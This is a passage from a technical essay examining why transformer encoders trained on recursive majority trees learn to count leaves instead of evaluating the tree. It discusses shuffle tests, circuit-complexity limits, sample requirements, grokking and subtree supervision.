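If shuffling rarely changed the value at the root, even a perfect evaluator would stay accurate, and the test would show little. To check for this, Liu and colleagues also scored the exact tree evaluator on the shuffled leaves.

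### How far should an exact evaluator fall?

A shuffled input has only its leaf sum in common with the original. Among inputs with *m* ones, the old root and the new root are therefore two independent draws. Code the roots as −1 and +1, and let *g*(*m*) be the average root among inputs with *m* ones. The product of the two roots is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, and for a given *m* it averages *g*(*m*)². The control's expected accuracy is therefore

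½(1 + the average of *g*(*m*)² over all inputs).

That average is the share of the root's variance that the leaf sum can explain. It is at least as large as the share that a linear formula explains, which is (3/4)^*d* at depth *d*, the square of the correlation between the leaf sum and the root. So apart from sampling error, the control cannot fall below

½(1 + (3/4)^*d*).

The exact value is slightly higher, because the best curve through the data fits a little better than the best straight line.

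| Depth | Lower bound (%) | Exact value (%) | Reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.1 | 72.9 | not reported |
| 4 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| 6 | 58.9 | 59.0 | 56.4 |

At depths 4 and 5, the reported values are within sampling error of the exact ones. At depth 6, the reported value is 2.5 points below the bound. The standard error with 5,000 examples is about 0.7 points, so a gap this large would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand tries. The paper doesn't explain the low value. Perhaps the control used fewer examples, or the number is a mistake. The gap doesn't affect the conclusion, because an exact evaluator would lose 41 points at depth 6 and the encoder lost 0.2.

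The same paper also checks that the test works on trained networks. With the help of subtree labels, some encoders had exceeded 99 per cent at depths 3 and 4. On shuffled inputs, those encoders scored 72.4 and 66.7 per cent, almost exactly what a perfect evaluator would score.

Shuffling also caps any model's accuracy at that of the best counting rule, because the shuffled leaves carry no information about the old label beyond their sum. An encoder that scored 90 per cent on depth-4 trees would have to lose about 15 points, since counting gets 75.0. For such a model, we learn nothing from the shuffle test that we didn't already know from its accuracy. The test is more useful for a model that scores no better than counting, or on a task where nobody knows how well counting can do.

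### Unchanged accuracy and unchanged predictions

A model can depend heavily on order and still look like a counter if we compare only its accuracy before and after shuffling. Suppose a model takes a weighted vote over the 729 leaves of a depth-6 tree, where a random half of the leaves have weight 3 and the rest have weight 1. Moving a 1 from a light leaf to a heavy one can change the result, and a full shuffle changes about 20 per cent of the model's predictions. But its accuracy stays at about 66 per cent, because the weights are unrelated to how the tree groups the leaves.

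To see why, split the root into two parts: its average over all arrangements of the same leaves, and a remainder that depends on the arrangement. Split the model's prediction in the same way. With both coded as −1 and +1, the accuracy lost to shuffling is exactly

½ × the average of (root's remainder × prediction's remainder).

The shuffle test gives zero both when the model ignores order and when it uses order in a way that is uncorrelated with the tree. It therefore detects only the use of order that matters to the tree.

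Counting how many individual predictions change would detect both. Researchers who compress language models to save memory have had the same problem with accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports compressed models whose accuracy was almost the same as the original's, although up to 13.6 per cent of their answers had flipped.

Liu and colleagues don't report flips, but their accuracies suggest there were few. If *N* predictions flip, and each flip is as likely to help as to hurt, the number of correct answers typically changes by about √*N*. The weighted vote would flip about 1,000 of 5,000 predictions, so its measured accuracy would typically move by about 0.6 points by chance. In the paper's seven before-and-after comparisons for encoders trained only on root labels, accuracy never moved by more than 0.2 points, and in four it was unchanged to one decimal place. If each comparison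 used all 5,000 test inputs, these results fit a flip rate of about 1 per cent far better than a rate of 20 per cent. The encoders were probably close to permutation-invariant, which is a stronger conclusion than unchanged accuracy would normally support.

### Tests built from the tree's symmetries

Counting flips still doesn't show whether a model uses the right groups, since the weighted vote and the exact evaluator both change many predictions. One test uses pairs of inputs with equal leaf sums and different roots. Each pair is made by shuffling an input until its root changes, which happens on about 41 per cent of shuffles at depth 6. A permutation-invariant model gets exactly one of each pair right, and an exact evaluator gets both.

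Another test compares two kinds of swap. Swapping sibling leaves, or two whole subtrees with the same parent, never changes the root's value. Swapping subtrees with different parents sometimes does. A depth-6 tree has nine subtrees of 81 leaves each, and their values behave like nine fair coin flips. Swapping two of these subtrees that have different parents changes the root's value one time in eight. For this to happen, the two subtrees' values must differ, the swap must change the value of exactly one of their parents, and the root's other two children must disagree so that this parent decides the vote. Each condition has probability one half, given the ones before it.

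Both swaps move the same number of leaves and keep the leaf sum, so a difference between them can only come from the grouping. Here is how three rules would do on all these tests at depth 6:

| Test | Counting (%) | Weighted vote (%) | Exact evaluator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original order | 68 | 66 | 100 |
| Accuracy, shuffled | 68 | 66 | 59 |
| Predictions changed by shuffling | 0 | 20 | 41 |
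| Accuracy on equal-sum pairs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Predictions changed by swapping sibling subtrees | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predictions changed by swapping subtrees with different parents | 0 | 10 | 12.5 |

Both kinds of swap are needed, because a model whose output doesn't change when siblings are swapped may have learned the tree or may only be counting tokens.

An encoder might also learn only part of the tree. To check, we can shuffle the groups of three leaves while keeping each group intact. An encoder that computes the lowest level correctly and then counts the results would not change its answers, although it would lose accuracy when we shuffled the single leaves. Repeating this with groups of nine, then 27, would show how many levels the encoder computes. Liu and colleagues ran none of these tests. The tests would probably add little for encoders that score no better than counting, but would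 be more informative for a model that scores between counting and perfect accuracy.

Software engineers call this general approach metamorphic testing. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes it as checking that outputs stay the same, or change predictably, when the tester changes the input in a controlled way. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for each input, only how the answers should be related. Large language models fail some simple tests of this kind. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question consistently lowers accuracy, even in the strongest models it tested.

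Some evidence suggests that networks become insensitive to changes that preserve the input's meaning as they become able to do the task. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) trained networks on an artificial hierarchical task in which different combinations of features can mean the same thing. The networks needed the same amount of training data to become insensitive to swaps between these "synonyms" as to learn the task.

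### Shuffled words

Years before the majority-tree experiment, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the inputs of language models in *Out of Order*. They tested classifiers built on BERT and two related models on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. They kept only examples that the classifiers got right, balanced the two classes so that guessing would score 50 per cent, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. On five of the six yes-or-no tasks, 76 to 89 per cent of the predictions stayed the same. Swapping two nouns, which often changes the meaning but keeps the grammar intact, left 86 to 98 per cent of predictions unchanged on those five tasks.

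On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7 per cent. The classifiers rejected most of the shuffled sentences, usually correctly, but they were scored against the original labels, so a rejection counted as an error whenever the original sentence had been grammatical. An exact tree evaluator also loses accuracy on shuffled leaves when it is scored against the original labels.

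In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair. For 98.7 per cent of the pairs in MNLI, a widely used dataset, the model RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one version. This result is less striking than it sounds, because random guessing among three labels would almost always be right at least once in 100 tries.

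When RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it also labelled 71 per cent of the shuffled versions correctly on average. When it had labelled the original incorrectly, the figure was 38 per cent. A model that ignored word order would score 100 and 0 per cent. RoBERTa was therefore using order in some way, even though shuffling often left its label unchanged.

Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to make low-confidence predictions on shuffled sentences. The share of pairs for which the model labelled at least one shuffle correctly fell from 98 to 33 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences stayed at about 91 per cent. So two models can do equally well on ordinary text and respond very differently to shuffling.

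These results are harder to interpret because natural text differs from the majority tree. The tree's inputs are coin flips, so a shuffled input is as typical as the original and has its own correct root. Shuffling a sentence usually produces something that is no longer a sentence. Sinha and colleagues point out that what follows from it is technically undefined, so it's unclear what a good model should answer.

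Word order is also often redundant. "Throws rock the Sam" can hardly mean that the rock threw Sam. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained a model to put shuffled sentences back in order. It succeeded on 94.8 per cent of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", but only 50.6 per cent of sentences like "Sam beats John", where only the order shows who did what. They also found that RoBERTa's predictions tended to stay the same after shuffling when the original order was easier to recover, although the statistical uncertainty was large. A language model may therefore seem to ignore word order because it can partly reconstruct the order from the words. An encoder can't do this with a majority tree, because a shuffled 1 doesn't indicate its original position.

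*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) avoids both problems by using well-formed sentences. The dataset contains 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. Some pairs have the same meaning, while others differ, as "flights from New York to Florida" does from "flights from Florida to New York". A model that looks only at which words are present fails on such pairs, as it does on tree inputs with equal sums and different roots. Models trained on earlier datasets scored below 40 per cent, but including pairs of this kind in the training data raised accuracy to 85 per cent. The earlier failure therefore came at least partly from training data that rarely required the models to use word order.

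Recent studies also suggest that the result of a shuffle test depends heavily on the task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, shuffled the words of MNLI and of ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Six large language models kept 32 to 52 per cent of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 2 to 26 per cent on ANLI. From this and similar tests, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to damaged input is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model.

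Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the written reasoning of three large language models and then had the models answer immediately. Shuffling the lines lowered scores on competition mathematics by at most 0.4 points. The paper's summary applies this finding to all three of its subjects, but its detailed results show losses of 2 to 10 points on programming problems. The mathematics result is also limited evidence, because a finished chain of reasoning usually contains the answer. A model may be able to find that answer in shuffled lines even if it needs the right order to work out a solution.

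## Is the failure one of capacity, data or training?

The encoders might have learned to count because four layers are too few to compute the tree, because 20,000 examples are not enough to learn the grouping, or because training doesn't find a solution that the network could represent. We can rule out the first two explanations for trees with 27 and 81 leaves, but it is less clear whether we can for trees with 243 and 729 leaves.

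### One layer for each level of the tree

A transformer can evaluate a majority tree with one layer for each level, so the encoders' four layers were enough at depths 3 and 4. In the first layer, each leaf position attends equally to the three leaves in its group and receives their average. The feed-forward step rounds this average to 0 or 1, so all three positions hold their group's majority. In the second layer, each position attends equally to its block of nine leaves. Each of the block's three groups contributes three copies of its value, so the groups count equally in the average, and rounding it gives the block's majority. In the last layer, the CLS position attends equally to all the leaves and obtains the root's value in the same way.

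Attention weights are never exactly zero, so leaves outside the block get some attention, but the threshold still gives the right answer as long as they get less than a quarter of the total.

The network also has to determine from the position vectors which leaves share a group. At depth 4 there are 82 positions, including CLS, and their sine and cosine vectors of width 128 are linearly independent. Some linear map therefore gives the three members of every group the same code, which lets attention pick out the group. The map may need large weights, because the fastest wave has a period of about 6.3 positions, twice the length of a group, so the vectors change only gradually from one group to the next. That could make the groups harder to learn, but the network can still represent them.

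A layer could even handle two levels at once, so three layers would cover a tree of depth 6. Three of the layer's four attention heads would each average one of the three groups in a block of nine, and the feed-forward step would compute the block's value from the three averages. The averages have only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations, and the feed-forward step has 512 hidden units.

The number of layers is therefore not an obvious obstacle even for the deepest trees. The size of the position vectors is a tighter constraint, because at depth 6 the encoder would have to distinguish 243 groups using vectors of only 128 numbers. Marked and labelled subtrees let the encoders of Liu and colleagues succeed at depths 3 and 4 but were not enough at depths 5 and 6, so limited capacity could still be part of the explanation at those greater depths.

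### Trees of every depth

Researchers usually use circuit complexity to study questions such as whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers could evaluate trees of every depth. Circuit complexity is the study of how large a circuit, or network of logic gates, a problem requires. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output.

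TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 when enough of them are 1. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs and depth that grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but nobody knows whether the two classes are equal.

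Recursive majority is in NC1. The majority of three bits is

(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and (*a* or *b*)),

which takes four gates and a depth of three. A tree with *n* leaves has log₃ *n* levels, so the whole circuit has depth 3 log₃ *n*. For 729 leaves, that means a depth of 18 and 1,456 gates.

Liu and colleagues connect this to transformers through a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. Under the theorem, a transformer can compute only functions in TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input length. The same work contains a partial converse, according to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). For any function in TC0, some constant-depth transformer computes it when the input comes with a suitable string of instructions. If recursive majority were outside TC0, no fixed-depth transformer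 of this kind could evaluate trees of every size.

Nobody has proved that recursive majority is outside TC0. This is hard because it is equivalent to proving that TC0 and NC1 differ. The majority of *a*, *b* and 0 is "*a* and *b*", and the majority of *a*, *b* and 1 is "*a* or *b*". Any circuit in NC1 unfolds into a tree of "and" and "or" gates with polynomially many leaves, once we move the negations down to the leaves. Giving each gate a third child whose leaves are all 0 or all 1 produces a majority tree that is still of polynomial size. A family of TC0 circuits for recursive majority would therefore solve every problem in NC1.

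Stronger results exist for monotone threshold circuits, which have no negations and no negative weights. Liu and colleagues report that Andrew Yao showed in 1989 that removing a single layer can make such circuits much less powerful, and that Johan Håstad and Mikael Goldmann strengthened the result in 1991. For every *t*, a tree of alternating "and" and "or" gates with depth *t* and linear size can compute a function that monotone threshold circuits of depth *t* − 1 need exponential size to compute.

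That theorem uses trees whose gates have many inputs, so it doesn't directly cover the balanced majority tree. But we can replace each large gate with a small tree of two-input gates and add constant leaves as before. So no monotone threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size compute recursive majority for every *n*.

This result doesn't apply to transformers, because they have negative weights. Håstad and Goldmann noted that much shallower threshold circuits can compute their hard functions if negative weights are allowed. For recursive majority, the layer-by-layer construction is monotone and needs more layers as the tree grows. If constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size exist for this problem, the theorem implies that they must contain steps where an extra 1 counts against an intermediate result, even though an extra 1 at the leaves can never turn the root from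 1 to 0.

### Has the open problem moved?

Complexity theory advanced very quickly in 2026, so any older statement that superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits are an open problem needs checking. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still described them as a central open problem, and strong bounds were missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. Some work on transformers assumes that constant-depth circuits are weaker. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), for example, relies on standard assumptions of this kind for its hardness result.

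The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is an index of results that an OpenAI model produced by early October. It includes a proof that randomness does not enlarge the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory and a new result on depth-three circuits, but no separation of TC0 from NC1.

In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It shows that computing the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

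*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), also from November, proves that some problems need ordinary Boolean circuits whose size grows faster than linearly, even when the gates can compute any function of two bits. But a bound like *n*^1.1 is still polynomial, so a result of this kind doesn't separate TC0 from NC1. No separation seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

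Even a separation between these classes would explain little about the trained encoders, because the classes describe behavior as inputs grow without limit, while each encoder was given trees of one size. Liu and colleagues reasonably use the theory to argue that computing deep trees is "a nontrivial capability", but the theory cannot explain why a four-layer network fails on trees with 27 leaves.

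### Do 20,000 examples reveal the groups?

A simple search for the sibling groups would code the leaves as −1 and +1, multiply the values in every set of three leaves, and measure how well each product correlates with the root label. For three siblings in a tree of depth *d*, the true correlation has absolute value 2^−*d*. For most other sets of three it is zero, and for the rest its absolute value is at most a quarter of the siblings' value.

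With 20,000 examples, a measured correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of 1/√20,000, or about 0.007. Any one unrelated triple is unlikely to look important, but the search covers thousands or millions of triples, and the largest chance correlation can be several times the standard error. We can estimate its typical size by treating the chance correlations as independent and normally distributed.

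| Depth | Triples to check | Correlation of siblings | Largest chance correlation | Examples needed to reveal all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,925 | 0.125 | 0.026 | about 1,700 |
| 4 | 85,320 | 0.063 | 0.032 | about 10,500 |
| 5 | 2,362,041 | 0.031 | 0.036 | about 58,000 |
| 6 | 64,304,604 | 0.016 | 0.040 | about 295,000 |

At depths 3 and 4, the siblings are easy to identify. The search at depth 4 takes about 1.7 billion simple operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. A short program can then replace each group of siblings with its majority and repeat the search on a tree one level shallower, where the correlations are twice as large. It could therefore recover the entire tree from the same kind of training set on which the encoder reached only 76 per cent, so lack of data can't explain the failure at these depths.

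Depth 5 is borderline. Sampling error raises some of the siblings' correlations and lowers others, so about 19 of the 81 groups would have correlations above the largest chance correlation, and the rest would be indistinguishable from unrelated triples. At depth 6, probably none of the 243 groups would be distinguishable.

These limits apply only to this search. A program restricted to consecutive groups could use the sum of all 243 sibling products at depth 6, whose correlation with the root (0.24 in absolute value) is far above the noise. It would have only three groupings to search, because a regular division into threes can start in only three places.

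Even without that assumption, 20,000 labels almost certainly determine the tree. There are 729!/6^364, or about 2^4946, ways to arrange 729 leaves in a majority tree. The hardest wrong trees to rule out swap two leaves between neighbouring groups. Such a tree gives the wrong root on about one input in 128, or about 156 of the 20,000 training examples. A search through every possible tree would almost certainly reject all the wrong ones, but there are far too many trees to search.

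So the information is present at every depth, but the amount of work needed to extract it changes with depth. We don't know how an encoder compares with the triple search. The encoder's position vectors give neighbouring leaves similar codes, which could help it find consecutive groups with fewer examples. But it has to learn the groups and the majority rule together, through many small changes to its weights.

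### Would longer training help?

If a suitable network and enough data are both available at depths 3 and 4, the likely cause of the failure is training, which may have stopped too soon. Each run ended after 15 passes through the data without improvement, or about 4,700 updates if the batch size was a typical 64.

Learning to work out a tree from ordinary positions can take much longer than that. In the tree-rewriting experiments by He and colleagues, models took about 62,400 steps to learn to add each parent's value with ordinary position codes, and about 50,200 when given each node's place in the tree. For a rule that added the value of a sibling's left child, the figures were 37,100 and 17,900. Those models also had a correct output for every node to learn from.

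*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that stopping training early can hide a model's ability to learn tree structure. "Grokking" means an improvement on test data that comes long after a model has mastered its training data. Murty and colleagues trained language models on three tasks: closing nested brackets, turning English statements into questions, and changing the tense of a sentence. The training examples fitted both a rule based on tree structure and a simpler rule that ignored it. Only the tree-based rule worked on the new structures in a separate test set.

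"The dog that can bark has slept" becomes the question "has the dog that can bark slept?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "has", to the front. A rule that moves the first auxiliary verb would wrongly move "can". Both rules give the same question when no clause like "that can bark" comes before the main clause's auxiliary.

When accuracy on ordinary validation examples levelled off, the models still scored below 40 per cent on the new structures in the question task and below 50 per cent in the tense task. Murty and colleagues kept training for 300,000 steps, and the averages over ten random seeds rose to somewhat below 90 per cent in the question task and somewhat below 80 per cent in the tense task. Several runs were nearly perfect. Earlier researchers had stopped training when validation accuracy stopped improving, and had concluded that transformers fail these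 tests completely.

Success also depended on the number of layers. Murty and colleagues trained models with two to ten layers and counted how many seeds eventually passed 80 per cent on the new structures. Models of intermediate depth usually did, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. To find out why, the researchers measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate each model's internal computation. The most successful depth had the highest score. Weight size and attention concentration grew in all the models, and neither distinguished the successful models from the rest.

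Longer training helped Murty and colleagues' models find the tree, but it might not have helped the majority-tree encoders. Murty and colleagues' models had reached their maximum accuracy on ordinary examples before they found the tree, so validation accuracy could not show the change. On majority trees, counting is wrong on 20 to 32 per cent of ordinary inputs, so any progress towards the tree would raise validation accuracy and extend the run. Early stopping would have kept the encoders from finding the tree only if validation accuracy first had to stay flat for a long time.

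The training signal was also richer in the language tasks, where models learned to predict each next token, while a majority-tree encoder gets one bit for each example. The encoder has far more parameters than training examples, so it may be able to memorise the labels, which would leave little error to push it towards a better rule. Liu and colleagues don't report training accuracies, which would show whether this happened. Murty and colleagues did not study how the amount of data affects late learning, so we can't tell from their results whether 20,000 examples would be enough.

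A much longer run at depth 3 would take little compute and, if it succeeded, would show that the original runs stopped too soon. If it failed, we still wouldn't know whether the plateau was longer than the run or whether the model would keep counting however long it trained.

### What gradient descent can learn from final answers

Gradient descent seems to fail on some tasks even with plenty of data and long training. Abbe, Bengio and their co-authors proposed a measure called the globality degree to identify these tasks. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry usable information about the answer. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than polynomially as the input gets longer.

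Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph that is either one cycle of 2*n* vertices or two separate cycles of *n*, and the model must decide whether two given vertices are connected. Any *n* − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once *n* reached seven, even though every step used 512 fresh examples. For larger models too, the amount of training needed grew rapidly with *n*.

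Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. For a three-cycle variant of the cycle task, where the degree grows, they prove that it can't, under technical assumptions that include randomly chosen position vectors. This limit on learning, the "globality barrier", doesn't depend on what a transformer can represent, since a deep enough one can compute the cycle task.

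Recursive majority is on the easy side of the barrier because a model can beat guessing from token counts alone. Those counts give the leaf sum, whose correlation with the root is (√3/2)^*d*, or about *n*^−0.13, which shrinks slowly enough to be usable. The conjecture therefore correctly predicts that encoders will learn something, but it doesn't cover the step from counting tokens to computing the exact tree. Abbe and colleagues leave a measure of such later steps, a "globality leap", to future work.

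Once the leaf sum is known, a single leaf adds no information about the root, because every leaf has the same relation to the root and the sum already includes it, but a pair of leaves does add information. Among nine-leaf inputs with four ones, the root is 1 in 28.6 per cent of cases if two particular siblings are both 1, but in only 19.0 per cent if two particular leaves from different groups are both 1. In larger trees such differences shrink only polynomially with the number of leaves. If constant globality were the right test for later steps too, recursive majority would pass it. A theory of that kind would have to consider more than the number of leaves involved, perhaps how weak the signals are or how many pairs compete for attention.

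Abbe and colleagues also studied scratchpads, which let a model write intermediate results before it answers. Their negative theorem also covers scratchpads that get no direct supervision, so space for intermediate results alone did not remove the barrier. When training supplied the correct steps, the globality degree of the cycle task fell to three, and models learned it easily. Labeling the subtrees of a majority tree similarly divides the problem into steps that each depend on three earlier values.

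Davidovich and Ringel (2026) describe a different kind of bias in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*. They say that a transformer "captures" a task if, after training on small inputs, it can handle much larger ones with only a few more examples. For infinitely wide transformers, they derive an upper limit on the computation that a captured task can require, which is slightly above *T*³ steps for inputs of length *T*, or slightly above *T*² under an additional assumption.

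In their experiments, transformers handled sorting and simple string matching but failed at parsing with a context-free grammar, which also involves trees. They failed at shortest paths and maximum flow as well, although the limit would allow both. Computing a majority tree takes work that grows only in proportion to the number of leaves, so the limit is far too loose to explain why an encoder would count the leaves instead of computing the tree.

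## Does marking or supervising the subtrees help?

If training is the obstacle at depths 3 and 4, a richer training signal should remove it without any change to the network. Liu and colleagues marked the subtrees in the input to the same four-layer encoder, which made no difference. When they also supplied the subtrees' values, accuracy rose above 99 per cent on trees with 27 and 81 leaves, but this helped much less with 243 leaves and hardly at all with 729.

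### Markers alone

The markers are extra tokens, one after the last leaf of every subtree, with a different token for each height. If E1 stands for the end of a group of three and E2 for the end of a group of nine, a nine-leaf input might look like this:

1 1 0 E1 1 1 0 E1 0 0 0 E1 E2

Encoders trained on marked inputs with only root labels scored 80.0, 75.7, 70.8 and 68.5 per cent at depths 3 to 6. In this comparison, encoders without markers scored the same at depths 3 to 5 and 68.3 per cent at depth 6.

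Because the grouping is fixed, each marker is in the same place in every input and adds nothing that the positional encodings don't already contain. The markers could still have made the tree easier to learn, because a distinctive token may be easier to attend to than a position, and a marker's vector is a convenient place to store its subtree's value. But the markers don't make the root labels more informative, and the leaf sum is still the strongest signal in those labels. If the shape of the tree varied between inputs, the markers would carry information that the model couldn't get from position, so they might help more.

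### Markers with subtree labels

For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the markers and added a second loss. The root loss still comes from the classifier on the final CLS vector. For the auxiliary loss, another classifier reads the final vector at each marker and predicts the majority value of the subtree that ends there. The same auxiliary classifier serves all the markers. Training minimises

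*L* = *L*_root + *λ* *L*_aux, with *λ* = 1.

The two classifiers are separate, but they use vectors from the same encoder, so the auxiliary loss also changes the layers that produce the root prediction. Each training example now has 13 subtree labels at depth 3, 40 at depth 4, 121 at depth 5 and 364 at depth 6. These include the root's label, because the last marker ends the whole tree.

| Depth | Markers only: root accuracy (%) | Markers and labels: root accuracy (%) | Average accuracy over all subtrees (%) | Root accuracy lost by shuffling (points) |
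|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0 | 99.96 | 99.9 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 99.36 | 99.8 | 32.7 |
| 5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 98.7 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 0.5 |

The last three columns are for encoders trained with both markers and labels. The shuffle test moved the leaves but left the markers in place. The losses at depths 3 and 4 are about the same as an exact evaluator's. The loss at depth 6 is about 25 examples out of 5,000, which is within sampling error.

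The experiment did not test subtree labels without markers. It could have done so by attaching each label to the last leaf of its subtree, with a separate classifier for each height. Markers alone had no effect, and markers with labels worked at depths 3 and 4, but we don't know whether labels alone would have been enough. They may well have been, since the markers add no information about the grouping.

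The subtree labels also provide much of the information that an encoder trained only on root labels has to discover. At the lowest level, they provide thousands of solved examples of three-input majority for every group. Success at depths 3 and 4 therefore shows that gradient descent can find the solution with these labels, but not that it could find the groups without them.

### What did the depth-5 encoder learn?

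At depth 5, the encoder predicted subtrees with 98.7 per cent accuracy on average but the root with only 77.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues point out that the average mostly reflects the lower levels. It covers 121 subtrees: 81 of height 1, 27 of height 2, nine of height 3, three of height 4 and the whole tree. An encoder that guessed the values of the four tallest could still average 98.3 per cent if it got the rest right.

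An average accuracy of 98.7 per cent means about 1.6 errors per input. These errors are probably not all in the top four subtrees, because the encoder would then get those wrong 39 per cent of the time, and counting leaves would do better. But there would also be about 1.6 errors if the encoder predicted the top four only as well as counting leaves does and got 99.5 per cent of the others right. It would then have nearly correct values for the nine height-3 subtrees, and the root classifier would be failing to use them. Simply taking the majority of those nine values would predict the root correctly 89.5 per cent of the time if all nine were correct.

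Another possibility is that the encoder evaluates the lowest one or two levels and then counts the results. We can calculate how such rules would do on all three measurements:

| Rule at depth 5 | Average over subtrees (%) | Root (%) | Root after shuffling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the leaves in each subtree | 95.3 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Evaluate one level, then count | 98.5 | 75.0 | about 68 |
| Evaluate two levels, then count | 99.6 | 80.5 | about 65 |
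| Evaluate the whole tree | 100 | 100 | 62.2 |
| The trained encoder | 98.7 | 77.2 | 65.6 |

All three of the encoder's scores fall between the scores for evaluating one level of the tree and for evaluating two. This fits a network that has learned to evaluate the bottom of the tree but still counts above it. Both explanations are inferences from averages. The paper doesn't report accuracy at each height, which would help to decide between them.

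At depth 6, by contrast, the encoder was right on 53.0 per cent of the subtrees, and it would have scored 52.9 by answering every marker with the majority of all 729 leaves. So it probably didn't learn even the lowest level, although it had labels for all 243 groups of three. A shortage of layers can't explain this, because the lowest level needs only one. The input is 1,094 tokens long, so when attention is nearly uniform at the start of training, three particular leaves contribute very little to what each marker receives. The run may also have ended too soon. If early stopping depended on root accuracy, as the description of the training suggests, progress on the lower levels would have extended the run only if it also improved the root prediction. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the cause is optimisation, capacity or the design of the network.

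### Why labels on the steps help

Each leaf in a group of three has a correlation of 1/2 with the group's majority, and leaves outside the group have a correlation of zero. The correlations with a group label therefore directly identify the leaves that matter. Once the network has computed the group values, each subtree of nine leaves depends on three of those values in the same way. With only root labels at depth 4, all 81 leaves have the same correlation of 1/16 with the label.

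Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove that breaking a problem into small steps like this can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. In their main example, parity, the model sees *d* bits and must decide whether an unknown set of *d*/2 of them contains an odd number of ones. The intermediate labels form a binary tree, with the parities of pairs at the bottom, then of groups of four, and so on up to the answer.

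The model in the proof is a simple recurrent network that reads the bits and then writes out the tree's values one at a time. It predicts each value using the correct earlier values during training and its own earlier predictions at test time. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step, so training can treat the steps separately as long as each becomes accurate enough.

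The amount of training needed to learn a step grows exponentially with the number of earlier values the step depends on, but only polynomially with the length of the sequence. With intermediate labels, every step depends on two values. Without them, the answer depends on *d*/2 bits, so the bound on the training needed becomes exponential in *d*. Wies and colleagues combine this with an earlier negative result to show that, without the labels, full-batch gradient descent does little better than guessing unless it makes exponentially many updates.

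They also extend the positive result to every function computable in polynomial time. Such a function has a polynomial-size circuit, whose gate values can serve as the intermediate labels. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from final answers alone.

The experiments used transformers the size of BERT-base. On 32-bit inputs, the transformer learned easily with intermediate labels, but without them it learned nothing in more than two million steps.

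The steps of a majority tree are similarly small, but the theorem does not guarantee that Liu and colleagues' encoders will succeed, because they don't write the values out in sequence. They have to compute all the subtrees within four layers, and even in training they are never given the correct lower values as input for computing the upper ones. While its lower values are still wrong, an encoder has little except the leaf sum from which to learn the upper values. This could be why labeling every subtree was not enough at depths 5 and 6.

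The proven gap between learning with and without intermediate labels doesn't carry over to recursive majority either, because there, unlike in hidden parity, single leaves already help predict the root.

Subtree labels most plausibly help on majority trees because each step depends on only a few values. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that reasoning in steps can help for a different reason. A classifier's error, it argues, grows as a power of the number of possible answers, so splitting one choice among many answers into several smaller choices can reduce the total error, although it increases the error when there are few answers to begin with. This theory doesn't explain the majority-tree result, because the root of a majority tree has only two possible values and there is no large choice to split.

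### Removing the labels again

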